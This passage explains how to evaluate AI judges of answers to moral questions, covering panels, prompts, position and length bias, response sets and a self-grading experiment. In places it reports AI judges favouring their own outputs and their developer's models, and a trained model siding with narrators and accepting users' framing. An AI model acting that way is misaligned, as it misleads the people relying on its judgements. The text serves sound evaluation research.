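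In a panel, several models grade the same answer and the evaluator takes the majority or the average. *Philosophy Bench* used three judges this way. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2), but only 80% if they all make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that panels made of repeated samples add little when errors are correlated, so asking one model three times is a poor substitute for asking three different models.

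### What the prompt must fix

The prompt has to specify what the judge should grade, which ratings it can give, what each one means and what to do if none of them fits. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) includes a complete example prompt for deciding which of two options a text supports. The prompt contains the context, the question and both options, and the judge must answer with a single digit: 0 for the first option, 1 for the second and 2 for neither. For the loan question, 0 could mean "remind him" and 1 "keep quiet". Code 2 covers neutral texts, texts that support both options equally and requests for more information. An evaluator of moral advice should give hedges and requests for information separate codes.

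If the judge is supposed to grade the reasoning, the prompt should also state that either verdict can earn full marks. Otherwise the judge may take "grade this answer" to mean "decide whether this answer is right".

Sample grades in the prompt can make a judge more lenient. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the share of samples marked "yes" when judges graded answers to questions about videos. The higher the share, the more answers the judge accepted, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.79 on two collections. Mostly-"no" samples didn't make the judge correspondingly strict, although the paper tried only one such set per collection. An evaluator who includes sample grades for moral answers should balance good and bad answers, and the verdicts within each group. If all the good answers reach the same verdict, such as "remind him", the judge may learn to reward that verdict.

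Asking the grader for only a digit makes its output easy to process but can make the grades worse. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found that judges were generally less consistent when they had to answer without an explanation. On hard comparisons, the effect varied, and a few of the best models did slightly better without explaining. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that a thinking mode, in which the model reasons before it answers, made judges more robust to every bias tested. On one difficult set of comparisons, the thinking mode raised consistency by 5 to 12 percentage points.

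Evaluators should therefore record whether the judge's thinking mode was on, along with the exact model version, the full prompt, the order of the answers, the number of runs and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. They should also record how their program handles replies it can't parse. If it counts them as "keep quiet", for example, a change in the judge's formatting will look like a change in its verdicts.

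Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can also change which answer wins. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) found that this happened in 25% of the cases tested.

### Different grades for the same answer

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, tested judges without giving them reference answers, as is usual for contested questions. Each of 12 judges rated the replies to 5,000 sampled prompts ten times each at a temperature of 0.7. At least one rating in five differed from the score the judge gave most often, even for the most consistent judges, and the proportion rose to half or more for the least consistent.

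The judges also gave most replies high scores, which produced many ties. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B gave the better of two replies a strictly higher score only 50.1% of the time, and a score at least as high 92.6% of the time. It therefore tied the two replies in 42.5% of cases. (GPT-4's preferences determined which reply counted as better, so this is agreement between two models.)

One remedy uses the probabilities behind the rating instead of the rating itself. Suppose a judge is most likely to give both P and R a 4, with these probabilities:

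| Answer | Rating of 3 | Rating of 4 | Rating of 5 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40% | 50% | 10% | 3.7 |
| R | 10% | 50% | 40% | 4.3 |

The weighted average breaks the tie and doesn't vary from run to run. Girrbach and colleagues found that scores based on probabilities matched or beat ordinary ratings on pairs of replies, by up to 5 percentage points on average. But any average can hide a split, so the evaluator should also keep the probabilities for contested questions.

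Choices between two answers also vary. Yagubyan repeated the same comparisons 50 times on 29 tasks with two small OpenAI models, and their preference changed 13.6% of the time on average. Setting the temperature to 0 made the choices more consistent, but not fully.

### Order, length and style

A judge that always picks the first answer is repeatable but useless. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges for this fault by showing them each pair of chatbot replies in both orders. A judge that responds only to content should pick each position half the time. The table shows the results for five of the judges.

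| Judge | Distance from an even split | Choices for the favoured position |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | 50.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 58.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 62.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 69.2% |

The two lowest-ranked judges had a test–retest reliability above 0.95, so they would have looked excellent if the test had only been repeated in the same order. A strong model isn't necessarily a good judge, since GPT-5.4 did worse than the much older GPT-4o.

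The evidence on whether AI judges favor longer answers is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no connection between a reply's length and the judges' choices, with correlations below 0.011 for all 21 judges. This is surprisingly low, because better replies are often longer, so even an unbiased judge would pick longer ones somewhat more often. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, by contrast, judges without a thinking mode were consistent only about 74% of the time in tests of length bias. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 kinds of bias and found severe biases in most judges, including strong models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Evaluators should therefore test their own judge with padded answers.

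Style can change a grade even when the content stays the same. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two AI graders marked essays down for informal language and for phrasing typical of non-native speakers, while their marks for mathematics hardly changed. A borrower's friend who writes "its his money so u gotta tell him" could score lower than someone who gives the same reason in formal English. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites research showing that AI judges favour their own outputs, and that fake references and rich formatting sway both AI and human judges.

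### Sharing the answer's verdict

For moral questions, the most worrying possibility is that a judge gives higher marks to verdicts it agrees with. There seem to be no direct tests of this. *BiasScope* (2026), which searches for judges' biases automatically, lists "moral bias", a tendency to judge by one's own moral standards even when this leads to dismissing accurate information. That makes the bias plausible but doesn't show how common or strong it is in grades for moral answers.

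People seem to judge moral reasoning partly by whether they agree with its verdict. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), readers evaluated a model's moral reasoning, some of which contained errors. Their trust depended more on whether they endorsed the verdict than on whether they noticed the errors, and some may have treated a verdict they disliked as proof of a mistake. Language models learn from human writing and often from human ratings, so they could easily pick up the same habit.

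A detailed rubric may not prevent it. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) measured how much a judge's marks on the rubric's criteria explained its overall judgment. They found that judges departed severely from their rubrics on a popular test of chatbots. If a judge gives R and a well-argued case for keeping quiet the same marks on every criterion but always prefers R overall, something outside the rubric is affecting its choice, perhaps R's conclusion or perhaps its style.

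### Why agreement with the majority can mislead

Evaluators usually validate a judge by measuring how often it agrees with human labels, but this figure can overstate how well the two match. Norman and colleagues report 85% agreement but a kappa of only about 0.48 on one collection of chatbot replies. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which can't explain all of it. If raters chose two labels equally often, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, because the agreement figure leaves out pairs that people judged equal.

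On contested questions, the labels themselves are the bigger problem. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answers that say "remind him" and 40% prefer answers that say "keep quiet", whatever the quality of the reasoning. The majority label then always favours "remind him". A judge that ignored the reasoning and rewarded that verdict would agree with every label. The standard check would therefore select it over a judge that correctly picked the better argument, because that judge would disagree with the label whenever the better argument was for keeping quiet.

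*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) identifies another problem, which arises even when raters don't disagree. Most rating tasks force raters to pick one rating, though they may find more than one reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues propose having raters mark every option they find reasonable, and call the marked options a response set.

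Suppose Ana and Ben have to answer "yes" or "no" to whether Reference C ("No, he has forgotten and you need the money") is good advice. Both think either answer is reasonable, because it depends on how short of money the borrower is. Forced to choose, Ana picks "yes" and Ben picks "no". Their ratings look like complete disagreement, although their response sets are identical. If Ana had accepted only "yes" and Ben only "no", their forced ratings would have been the same. The ratings alone are therefore not enough to tell whether Ana and Ben have conflicting principles or share an uncertainty.

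Forcing raters to choose one rating when they find more than one reasonable can lead an evaluator to choose the wrong judge. Suppose ten raters all find both "yes" and "no" reasonable, but seven pick "no" when forced to choose because they prefer to be cautious.

| | Forced choice | Finds reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Ten raters | 7 "no", 3 "yes" | Both (all ten) |
| Judge X | "No" | Only "no" |
| Judge Y | "Yes" | Both |

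The standard check selects judge X over judge Y because only X matches the majority label. To compare response sets, the evaluator subtracts the judge's value for each option (1 if the judge accepts it, 0 if not) from the share of raters who accept it, then squares the differences and adds them. The error is (1 − 0)² + (1 − 1)² = 1 for X and 0 for Y. If a developer wanted to withhold advice only when fewer than half of people could call it good, relying on X would lead them to withhold advice that all ten raters could call good.

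Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models. Judges selected by standard checks performed up to 31% worse than those selected by comparing response sets. An earlier version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, covered only toxicity (offensive and abusive language). The final version added properties such as relevance, fluency and factual consistency, but no moral dilemmas. Answers to contested moral questions probably have more than one reasonable rating at least as often as the responses in these tasks, so the problem could well be worse for moral questions.

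The existing datasets recorded only forced choices, so the human raters' response sets were unknown. Guerdan and colleagues tried a range of assumptions about how often a rater who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. They could measure this rate for the judge models, and on one fluency task it ranged from 10% to 53%, depending on the model. The 31% loss is therefore a worst case under plausible assumptions rather than a typical one.

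They recommend defining an option such as "maybe" for cases where both "yes" and "no" are reasonable, so that all raters handle them the same way. If that isn't possible, raters should mark every option they find reasonable, which gives a "response set" for each item. Evaluators who already have ratings that allowed only one choice can collect both kinds of rating for a small sample and use it to estimate the missing response sets. In the experiments, 100 such pairs of ratings worked almost as well as full information. Response sets take more effort from raters, though, and some raters may mark everything to avoid taking a position. Control questions would help identify them.

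### A model that graded its own arguments

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) provides good evidence against judging a model by its agreement with itself when human labels are unreliable. The three Google DeepMind researchers wanted to know whether a model would judge moral questions better if they rewarded it for arguing well.

The researchers extracted dilemmas from four classic novels, including *Les Misérables*, and used a logic program to check that a character could fulfil either of two duties but not both. This left 156 dilemmas. A small model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight answers to each one from the perspective of an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. The same model then judged all 28 pairs of answers in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Training made the model more likely to write answers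 like the winners. The researchers also penalised long answers, because the judge would otherwise have favoured them.

The judge was reasonably good to begin with. On 15,000 pairs of arguments written by people, when it chose the same argument regardless of which was shown first, its choice matched the human raters' preference 78.5% of the time. Agreement rose to 93.3% when the human preference was strongest and fell to 55.0%, barely above chance, when it was weakest. A larger model from the same family agreed with three experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

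Training had these effects on the small model's own moral judgements:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes with the order of the options | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect or hedged | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever is telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became much more decisive and consistent, but not better at judging. It used "must" and "should" far more often, and reversing the options changed its verdict on ambiguous dilemmas less than half as often as before. It still sided with the narrator about as often. A model with this fault might tell the borrower that silence is fine, then tell the brother that the borrower should have spoken up. The model also accepted users' assumptions more often and did slightly worse on the fables.

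Consistency in one role didn't carry over to another. When the trained model judged human arguments, its preference depended on their order in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9%. Consistency was also easy to produce without training. With four sample answers in its prompt, the untrained model changed its verdicts on the ambiguous dilemmas with the order only 2.1% of the time, but it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of the advice posts.

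The researchers used one small model and trained each version only once. No human evaluated the trained model's arguments, and the fable test allows only one correct moral per fable. Since no version learned from a separate judge, the results can't show whether self-grading in particular caused the problems. The evidence that self-grading makes judgement worse is much weaker than the evidence that self-agreement can rise without judgement improving.

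Self-agreement is still useful for finding bad judges and pairs of answers that are close in quality. If a judge's choice depends on the order of the answers, it can't be based on their quality alone. The larger model's choice changed with the order in 16.6% of the pairs that people found nearly equal, but in only 2.6% of those where people clearly preferred one answer. An evaluator can therefore send human raters the pairs where a judge's choice changes with the order.

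### Checking a judge before using it

The evaluator should start by getting human ratings for a sample of the moral answers that the judge will grade, because a judge's success on other material is a poor guide to how well it will grade these. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 judges on one collection and 20th on another. Raters should mark every rating they find reasonable, and the evaluator should report the judge's agreement with them separately for clear and contested questions. A judge is unsuitable if it does badly on the clear questions, for example by passing advice to burgle the brother's house, however well it does on the contested ones.

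Next, the judge should grade the whole sample several times, with the same prompt and settings planned for the real grading. If it gives R a 4 in six runs out of ten and a 2 in the other four, the evaluator should report that spread or use the average of several runs. When the judge chooses between two answers, the evaluator should present each pair in both orders. The evaluator can count a preference that changes with the order as a tie, and should report how often preferences change.

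To test whether the judge favours verdicts it shares, the evaluator needs pairs of answers that reach opposite verdicts with equally good reasoning, such as these:

- "Tell him. You need the money, but it is his, and he trusted you with it."
- "Keep quiet. It is his money, but you need it, and he will never miss it."

People tend to prefer the argument for their own side, so a panel with equal numbers from each side should confirm that the two arguments in each pair are about equally good. The evaluator then asks the judge for its own verdict on each question in a separate conversation, and counts how often it prefers the answer that shares that verdict. With 100 pairs on different questions, an unbiased judge should do so about 50 times, and chance would rarely produce more than 60, so a score of 65 would be strong evidence of bias. A harder version of the test pairs a good argument for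 the verdict the judge rejects with a poor one for the verdict it accepts.

Finally, the evaluator should repeat these checks with judges from several developers. This helps reveal whether a judge favours its own developer's models and which results depend on the choice of judge. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), every judge found more political bias in Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia, than in Wikipedia, but some judges were much stricter than others. The comparison was therefore more trustworthy than any single judge's estimate of how many articles were biased. Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than agreement between independent people, since models trained on similar texts may share moral assumptions.

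When judges disagree, averaging their grades may hide the answers that most need attention. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) used four judges from different developers to classify 300 conversations by whether a model agreed with a claim, disagreed or stayed neutral. Each pair of judges disagreed on 10% to 22% of the conversations, mostly ones where the model's position was ambiguous. Human raters should read such cases. If a judge fails only the test with reversed verdicts, the evaluator can still use it to sort answers by what they recommend, but people should grade the reasoning.
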